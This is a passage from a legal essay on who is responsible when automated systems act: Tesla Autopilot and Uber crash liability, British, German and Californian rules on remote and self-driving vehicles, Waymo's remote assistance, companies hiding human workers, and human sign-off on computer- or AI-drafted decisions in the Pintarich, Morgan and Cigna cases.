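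The jury divided fault between McGee, a careless driver, and Tesla, the maker of a defective product, as it might have done if the steering column had snapped. McGee's two-thirds share doesn't measure how much of the driving he did. He was the driver, and nobody at the trial needed to deny it. Who brings the claim also matters. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiffs were the estate of the driver, who had been drinking, and his surviving passengers, and the jury cleared Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a victim outside the car. Blaming the driver is probably a weaker defense against people who were standing next to a parked car and had nothing to do with the Tesla or its driver.

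### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

In its motion to Judge Bloom, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because his foot was on the accelerator and no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. Tesla also argued that the jury should not have heard about other accidents, Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars or the company's handling of the crash data.

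The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla. The plaintiffs say the car was defective because it lacked three features: software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that checks whether the driver is watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. None was standard in 2019, and Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made. Braking for obstacles outside the lane could also make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind. The Chamber fears that companies will add no safety features if adding one now exposes them to liability for not adding three more.

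That is a reasonable worry about features that only help, such as a stronger seat belt. But the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot also made drivers less attentive and that Tesla exaggerated what the system could do. If so, a camera that monitors the driver is more like a guard on a saw than an optional extra. In CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that responsibility was shared but blames Tesla for misrepresenting Autopilot and deploying it recklessly. The appeals court could agree with the Chamber about the braking and still find that the jury had enough evidence on the other features.

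The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law centre, argues that a company that met industry standards and worked to reduce misuse cannot have been that culpable, especially when the jury put most of the blame on someone else. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, and Tesla says the evidence in that case was materially identical.

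Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla. They want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times what Tesla owes in compensation, or about $128 million. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, adds that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an outside researcher then retrieved it. A car's own logs, which the manufacturer may hold, are often the only detailed evidence of who or what was controlling the car.

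The accelerator is also central to a newer case, in which a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said Autopilot was on, and the woman's family sued both the driver and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not assign legal liability, then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. That finding should help Tesla, but it changes little about who was driving, because the human using a Level 2 system is the driver whether or not they press the accelerator.

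### The Uber test driver

Criminal courts have no equivalent of a 67–33 split. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to supervise. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, partly because its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. With 1.2 seconds left it identified an emergency but waited a second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid needless hard braking. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, which switched the system off. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

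Vasquez had been looking down for much of the journey. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. No one could have responded to the alert in time, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The prosecution's case, like the judgment in *Brouse*, depended on a failure to keep a lookout. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

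Uber never faced charges. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, but gave no detailed reasons. One may be that negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Prosecutors could accuse Vasquez simply of not watching the road. The NTSB criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its test drivers and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent, but those failings came from many decisions, probably by many people, and Arizona had few rules on testing for Uber to break. A prosecutor would have had to show that the failings together amounted to a crime by the company. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. The only criminal conviction was of Vasquez, who had the least say over how the system worked.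 Madeleine Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone".

### Britain's user-in-charge

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. A vehicle qualifies only if it can do so without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Even a system that drives well does not qualify if it needs a driver to watch it.

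While an authorised feature is driving, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control is the "user-in-charge". That person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can take action against the company that vouched for the vehicle, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. The user-in-charge must still be licensed, insured and sober, because these duties do not concern how the car drives. Injured people can claim from the vehicle's insurer under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Driverless taxis, which have no user-in-charge, come under separate rules.

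The handoff starts with a "transition demand". Suppose Amara's authorised car is driving itself along a motorway and cannot handle the roadworks ahead. The car signals that she must take control within a set period. Any lawful user must be able to notice the signal, and the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take over. Until the period ends, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and Amara keeps her immunity. If she takes the wheel early, she becomes the driver at that moment.

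If Amara does nothing, her immunity ends when the period does. The car must still deal safely with her failure to respond, for example by slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. But she may now be legally responsible for what it does, including an offence such as stopping where that is illegal. She has no control of the car one second before the deadline or one second after it, so only her duty changes. This applies the limit in *Packin*, since the law relieves her of the duty to drive and then restores it at a fixed time.

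Whether this arrangement is fair depends on how long the period is, and the Act does not set a number of seconds. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting its own emergency stop. That is longer than the 1.65 seconds McGee had or the 0.2 seconds Vasquez had, but it may not be enough for everyone. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers who have their hands back on the wheel may also not yet understand the traffic around them.

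The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. NHTSA saw the same risk of confusion in the name "Autopilot".

The Act became law in May 2024, but the immunity has no practical effect until the government makes regulations and authorises vehicles. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, no private motorist has the immunity yet. Since 2023, British drivers have been able to take their hands off the wheel on some motorways with Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. They are still responsible if the car speeds, just as Packin was.

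## Remote operation: advising a machine and controlling it

A driver using BlueCruise sits in the car, but a robotaxi usually carries nobody who could take over. When it gets stuck, a worker elsewhere helps it through either remote driving or remote assistance. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. In remote assistance, the worker gives information or advice, which the vehicle's own driving system may use or reject.

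Whether a remote worker controls a vehicle or only advises it depends on whose command moves the vehicle. If a worker turns a wheel in an office and the car turns with it, the worker is driving. If a car stops behind a lorry, the worker tells it that the lorry is parked, and the software plans a way round, the software is driving, even though the worker's answer got the car moving again. Similarly, a passenger who tells a taxi driver that the road is clear on the left helps with the driving but is not the driver.

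### Possession by robot

Remote driving assumes that people can act in a place where they are not physically present. An American court accepted this long before robotaxis, in a dispute over sunken gold. The steamship Central America sank in the Atlantic in 1857. A salvage company, the Columbus-America Discovery Group, found the wreck with a robotic submersible in 1988, according to Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016). Rivals were also searching for it, so the company asked the court to keep them away.

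Under maritime law, the first salvor to take possession of a wreck can exclude others and claim a large share of its value. Salvors usually took possession by sending down divers, who brought up property or helped raise the ship. *Robots in American Law* (2016), the law professor Ryan Calo's study of half a century of American decisions about robots, includes a case in which the wreck lay nearly a mile and a half down and the company sent only robots. The court ruled in 1989 that using robots was enough to take possession. In a passage reprinted in Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), Calo lists what the court required for "telepossession". The salvor had to locate the wreck, see it in live images, have a robot nearby that could handle objects there, and intend to control the wreck.

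Possession depends on controlling a thing and intending to control it. Divers were the usual means of control, but they were not required. The live images and the robot's ability to handle objects mattered because they let the people on the surface act on the wreck, not just locate it. Courts have since applied this test in other cases, including that of the Titanic.

Columbus-America wanted the court to treat the robots' work as its own. A company that operates vehicles remotely may prefer not to be treated as their driver, because drivers have duties and can commit offences.

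### Germany's distant driver

In Germany, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) defines steering a vehicle from outside as driving it. A remote operator is the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or have a duty to control it. An operator who walks away from the console while the car is moving is still the driver, because the duty remains. Amara is in a similar position after her transition demand runs out.

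The operator must be at least 21, have held a European licence for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it. Both the operator and the control equipment must be in Germany. The ordinance does not explain this location requirement, but one effect is that German police and courts can reach the operator. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the employment condition stops private owners from hiring an outside service to drive their cars home.

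The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period and limits remotely driven vehicles to 80 kilometres per hour. It uses the term *Fahrtverzug* for the distance a vehicle covers outside the operator's control because data takes time to travel. At the speed limit, a vehicle covers nearly seven metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds.

Treating the operator as if they were in the car works well for steering but badly for some other duties. German drivers must put out a warning triangle after a breakdown and wait at the scene of an accident. Bird & Bird asks how an operator in a control centre is supposed to do either, and the ordinance does not make this clear. The salvage company did not have this problem, because its robots could do everything that possession required.

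Remote assistance falls outside these rules. An English version of the draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024) explains that the country's earlier rules on autonomous vehicles could not cover remote driving because they assume that a driverless system does the driving. The earlier rules remain in force alongside the new ones and give certain duties to a "technical supervisor", who is not the driver. Someone who only advised a self-driving car would be closer to that role.

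### California's notices

California has concentrated on cars that have no human driver anywhere. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees such a car apparently break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to its manufacturer, a term that includes a company that fits self-driving technology to someone else's cars. The notice is much weaker than a traffic ticket, although the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that police can now "cite AV companies".

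The officer writes a notice recording the alleged violation, its time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the self-driving technology was on. After stopping the car, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the car had put people in danger. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

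A person who gets a ticket faces a fine and, after enough violations, the loss of their licence. A notice carries no penalty, as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out, and it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one. A notice is only an allegation, but it puts the incident on record with the DMV. Under the regulations it adopted, the California DMV can suspend or restrict a company's permit for several reasons, including an unreasonable risk of injury. A restriction might reduce the number of cars or the hours they run. Enough notices could therefore cost a company far more than fines would, but only if the DMV acts on them.

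The notice goes to the company whether or not a remote assistant advised the car, and the officer does not have to find out whether one did. Remote driving seems to be different, because under the draft definitions in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the notice applies to a car operating in autonomous mode, and a "driver" is a human who controls the car when it is not in that mode. If a person in an office is steering, the officer can therefore apparently ticket that person as an ordinary driver, much as in Germany.

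That driver could be difficult to find. California requires remote drivers and remote assistants to hold a valid driving licence, but the DMV has told the Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so either job can be done from abroad.

### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its remote staff assist its cars rather than control them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer specific requests from the driving system and do not watch the cars continuously. The system decides whether to use their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week.

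Each assistant covers about 43 cars, so the assistants cannot be secretly driving the whole fleet. But the cars could still need help often. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. If each answer took ten seconds, they would have time for ten answers per ride. The real number must be lower, since nobody is busy every second, but outsiders cannot tell how much lower.

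US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies for that number in February 2026. All seven refused to give it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The investigation also found that half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local driving licence. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

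Markey considers the longer delay dangerous, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. He concedes in his report that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second makes almost no difference to a car waiting at a standstill, and in an emergency a human would take too long to read the question anyway. Licensing is a better reason for concern, because an assistant may have to recognise an American road sign or signal.

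Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Staff who do this are driving the car remotely, even at low speed. Tesla's staff can therefore switch between assisting a car and driving it, and an investigator would probably need the car's logs to know which they were doing when something went wrong.

Some messages are harder to classify as advice or control. NTSB investigators report that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant in Michigan gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The software steered, but the assistant decided that the car should move and where. That sounds more like an order than advice. California still counts it as assistance, because its definition allows an assistant to give the car new goals. This seems right, since a taxi passenger also chooses the destination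 without being the driver.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's remote assistants are in a real sense drivers. He says that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo had told a Senate hearing that the human's answer is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He suggests that a Waymo may drop to Level 2, where the human is the driver, for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help.

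California's wording gives this some support. It defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, and the draft definition of that task includes recognising and classifying objects. An assistant who identifies a red light for the car seems to be doing that. But the regulations also define a remote assistant as someone who gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, which describes the same person better. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency revised both definitions to match the SAE standard after the industry objected to an earlier version. A court would probably apply the more specific definition and call the person an assistant.

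The pedal comparison is weaker. A car's computer may adjust how much power a press of the pedal produces, but the press is still an instruction to go faster, whereas an answer about a traffic light does not instruct the car to do anything. The Level 2 comparison does not fit well either, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road, while Waymo's assistants only answer the question they receive.

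More importantly, Koopman is right that being free to reject advice may mean little in practice. The taxi driver can glance left to check what the passenger said, but a car may request help with a traffic light because its software cannot identify the signal, and then it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The remote assistant can therefore decide what the car does without giving it a command.

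A car can also depend on advice that it is able to reject. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo said that its cars had sent a surge of requests to confirm what they had detected, and that some of the answers had come late.

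Koopman wants clear rules on remote assistants' qualifications, which country's law applies and who is accountable. Legislators can impose these rules without calling assistants drivers, as California has begun to do with licences and training. Making each assistant the legal driver would expose a worker who sees a street for a few seconds to penalties designed for someone who has been watching it all along.

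### Who passed the school bus?

On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, wrong advice led an empty Waymo to illegally pass a school bus. The facts come from the NTSB's preliminary record, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

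The Waymo sent its remote assistance service the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, bringing the total to six vehicles, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and nobody crashed.

The remote assistant answered a question of fact, and the software then set the car moving. The answer was wrong, and the car probably would not have passed the bus without it, but the assistant was not driving. Under a Texas law of 2017, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator for traffic purposes while the system is on, wherever the owner is. In law, therefore, Waymo passed the bus. Police had already taken this view of earlier incidents. Education Week (2026) reports that officers in Austin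 and Atlanta issued citations to the company, a stronger measure than a Californian notice.

A correct answer from the assistant would probably have prevented the violation, but it would not have changed who was operating the car. If the assistant had instead steered the car past the bus remotely, Waymo could have argued that its automated system was off and that the assistant was the operator.

The assistant's mistake could matter more in a claim for damages. If the car had hit a child, the family could have argued that the assistant was careless and that Waymo, if it was the employer, was liable for that carelessness. They could also have argued that the system was defective because it accepted an answer that its own cameras contradicted.

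Every company in Markey's investigation said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin incident casts doubt on this, as his report says, because the car had stopped for the bus on its own and then followed the assistant's advice. But one incident cannot show how often cars reject bad advice, and the companies have not released the data that might. Markey also asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain the incident, since the assistant was in Michigan and the car was standing still.

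Some coverage already blames the assistant. The headline of *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, goes further than the NTSB, which says it is still determining the probable cause. The assistant's error also cannot fully explain Waymo's trouble with school buses. Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Assistants may have contributed to some of those cases too, but Waymo responded by updating the software in 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB later began investigating another incident in Austin, on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

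### Hidden workers

Waymo says openly that people help its cars, and the dispute is over how much. In two American cases from 2025, authorities said companies had misled investors about the people doing the work.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, issued an order finding that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated human order-taking. In fact, the great majority of orders taken by the version in use had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again but imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

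In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The SEC also brought a civil case. Nate offered to complete purchases from online shops with a tap. Prosecutors allege that Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI did this, while workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. Prosecutors say the actual automation rate was effectively zero.

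The workers' involvement did not change who bought what. A shopper who orders shoes through an app has bought them, whether software or a person in Manila types in the address. The workers' involvement mattered because the law on misleading investors depends on whether a statement is true, and the companies' statements were about how little the humans did. Employing people to finish the orders would have been legal if the companies had disclosed it.

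The same law applies to robotaxi companies that sell shares. If one told investors that its cars rarely needed human advice, the truth of that statement would depend on how often the assistants step in. All seven companies refused to give Markey that number.

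## AI-drafted decisions: what it takes for a person to have decided

Presto and Nate told investors that software was doing work that people did. A signature on an AI-drafted decision can create the opposite false impression, that a person did work the software did. This matters when the law assigns a decision to a particular person, such as a minister, a judge or a doctor. Deciding is partly a mental act, so someone who signs a refusal without thinking about it may not have done what the law requires.

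### The one who decides must hear

American courts dealt with this problem before there were computers. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set maximum fees for the agencies that bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required him to give them a "full hearing" first. The agencies sued, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence and arguments, and knew of them only from talking to department employees. A lower court struck out these allegations. The US Supreme Court restored them in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) because, as Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear". Wallace's own description of the procedure did not settle whether he had done so.

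Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, so Wallace did not have to sit through the testimony. But the officer who made the decision then had to consider the evidence.

When the case went back to the lower court, Wallace testified that he had dipped into the record, read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and signed findings that his staff had drafted, with a few changes to the rates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court said that courts should not probe an official's mental processes if the official has given the required hearing. It still struck down the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn the government's case and answer it. In a 1941 decision in the same dispute, the Court added that nobody should have questioned Wallace about his reasoning, any more than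 a litigant may question a judge. Later courts have allowed such questions mainly when there is strong evidence of bad faith or when the official left no findings to examine.

Officials therefore have a duty to consider the case, but the people affected can rarely check whether they did. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that software called Chinook had made the decision to refuse the permit. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, using material that software had assembled. The court then considered only whether the refusal was reasonable.

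### Drafts by staff and drafts by software

Ministers and judges have long signed what other people wrote, and the law justifies this in two ways. Sometimes the signer considers the draft and adopts it, as Wallace said he had. In other cases, the law lets a member of staff decide in the senior person's name. English courts accepted this in *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), reasoning that no minister could personally make every decision that Parliament assigns to ministers.

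Using software to draft a decision can fit the first justification, because Hughes cared whether Wallace had considered the evidence, not who had typed the findings. But the signer may have to check more than when a person wrote the draft. An official can ask a human assistant what a summary leaves out and discipline one who made things up, whereas a program can fluently describe a document that does not exist.

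The second justification depends on a human with authority having thought about the case. A junior official has done that when a minister signs the official's decision without reading it. The justification does not apply when a program writes a refusal and an official signs it without reading it, because nobody has decided the case unless legislation counts the program's output as a decision.

### The letter nobody read

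An Australian court considered that possibility in a tax dispute. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of returns late, and in November 2014 the tax office billed him for about A$1.16 million. About A$335,000 of this was interest, which the office can waive. His accountant asked it to waive all of the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax itself in a lump sum while the office considered the interest. Pintarich may have understood from their phone call that this payment would end the matter.

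Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it without Celantano reading it. It read, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Pintarich's bank lent him the money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

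The Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, waived the interest, as Pintarich claimed. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano, the tax officer, wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much interest. He had decided when Pintarich should pay but had reached no conclusion about the interest, so nobody had decided to waive it.

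Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Kerr thought that if Celantano had dictated a letter, got back a version with the wrong contents and signed it without checking, the tax office could not have disowned it. He added that automated systems now make decisions with no human mental process, so a definition that requires one may be becoming "an artefact of the past".

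The majority replied that the facts were unusual and that an agency would normally need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. They also conceded that their definition might not suit every issue. They had to distinguish an earlier case in which two organisers had each applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council approved one application, and a court held that in doing so it had decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered refusing it.

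In *Morgan*, the livestock agencies complained that the person with authority had not thought about their case. In *Pintarich*, the tax office made that argument about itself, to avoid being bound by its own letter. The requirement of a mental process protects people who want someone to consider their case properly, but it hurts people who have relied on what looks like a decision. Kerr's approach deals with this better, because he regarded a decision made without proper thought as a defective decision, which normally has effect until a court sets it aside. That would not protect everyone, because Australian agencies can sometimes disregard their own invalid decisions, but the tax office chose not to rely on that rule in *Pintarich*.

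Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but he raised these points too late for the court to rule on them. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

### Laws that let a computer decide

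Legislators can remove the need for a mental process by declaring that a computer's output counts as the official's decision. Kerr pointed to Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decision counts as the government agency's. Australia's Migration Act has a similar provision, and also lets the minister replace a computer's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working properly.

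A law of this kind probably would not have helped Pintarich, because it covers programs that an agency has set up to make decisions, and Celantano was using a program to write letters. Such a law also suits some decisions better than others. A program can easily check whether someone has already registered a business name, but it is much harder to program a judgement that waiving a person's interest would be "fair and reasonable". OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, warns that Senate committees will look closely at any bill that lets a computer make discretionary decisions. They are concerned, among other things, that the program will apply fixed criteria to cases that should each be considered on their merits.

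Australia has not yet reformed the general law. In 2023 a royal commission found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, had been unlawful, and called for legislation on automated decisions in government. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government said the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). That September, Kate Chaney MP introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* to create one without waiting for the government.

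From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require privacy policies to include key details about automated decisions, according to HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025). People may learn from this that a computer is involved, but not whether a letter like Pintarich's is binding.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna nominally decided whether treatments were medically necessary. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of the conditions for which Cigna will cover each test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor to deny. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

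According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at the average speed would have taken about 40 hours, or one work week.

Cigna disputes this account and calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. The company says there that PxDx was designed to speed up approvals, and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

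The patients sued in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to determine whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system to deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that no reasonable reading of the plans would let an algorithm decide so long as a medical director "pushes the button". Under California law, only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd held that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of this law too, because the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm in the 1.2 seconds they spent on each request.

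At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so he made no finding about what the doctors did. Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims and they offered nothing to rebut it. The judge also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. The remaining patients could still argue that Cigna had broken its promise about who would decide, without having to show that a doctor would have approved payment.

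One of those three left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, proposed a deadline of 29 October for the other two to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and one in January 2027 for Cigna's opposition. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

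The California law that Drozd applied forbids any "individual" other than a qualified clinician to deny care. An insurer could argue that software is not an individual and so falls outside the ban. A newer California law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, closes that gap by forbidding AI tools to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, which is more than a doctor could do in 1.2 seconds.

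The clicker agents in *Glasser* did no more thinking than the Cigna doctors allegedly did, but their clicks counted because the rule in that case depended on what started the call. The Cigna plans promised a doctor's determination, which a click cannot supply. When a rule depends on a decision, the quality of the human's attention can become part of the legal test.

### Judges who withdrew their orders

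In 2025, two federal judges were in a position like the tax office's after flawed documents went out in their names. In July, Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the state's lawyers found that the order named parties who were not in the lawsuit, misquoted the law and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case.

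Wingate withdrew it. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* quotes his explanation that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, and that the court had published an early draft that "should have never been docketed". Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a securities case after an intern used ChatGPT for research without permission. TribLive reports that Neals attributed the ruling's release to "human error".

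Senator Charles Grassley, who had demanded the explanations, replied that the role of the clerk and the intern "ultimately doesn't matter". He points out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that lawyers cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague. He is right that the judges are responsible, because judges choose their staff and control what leaves their chambers. But their responsibility does not show that either judge had decided what the draft contained.

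Kerr had used court orders as an example in *Pintarich*. He wrote that an order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended, and that courts have procedures for correcting the mistake. Wingate's order shows why this is sensible, since Mississippi's officials could not be expected to ignore it on the theory that the judge had not meant it. Wingate has since introduced a second independent review of every draft and requires staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cite, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals has banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions.

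### What a signature proves

A signature seems to make the signer answerable without showing that the signer decided. Wingate and Neals had to answer for documents that their staff had produced with AI, and Drozd refused to accept a doctor's sign-off as proof that the doctor had decided.

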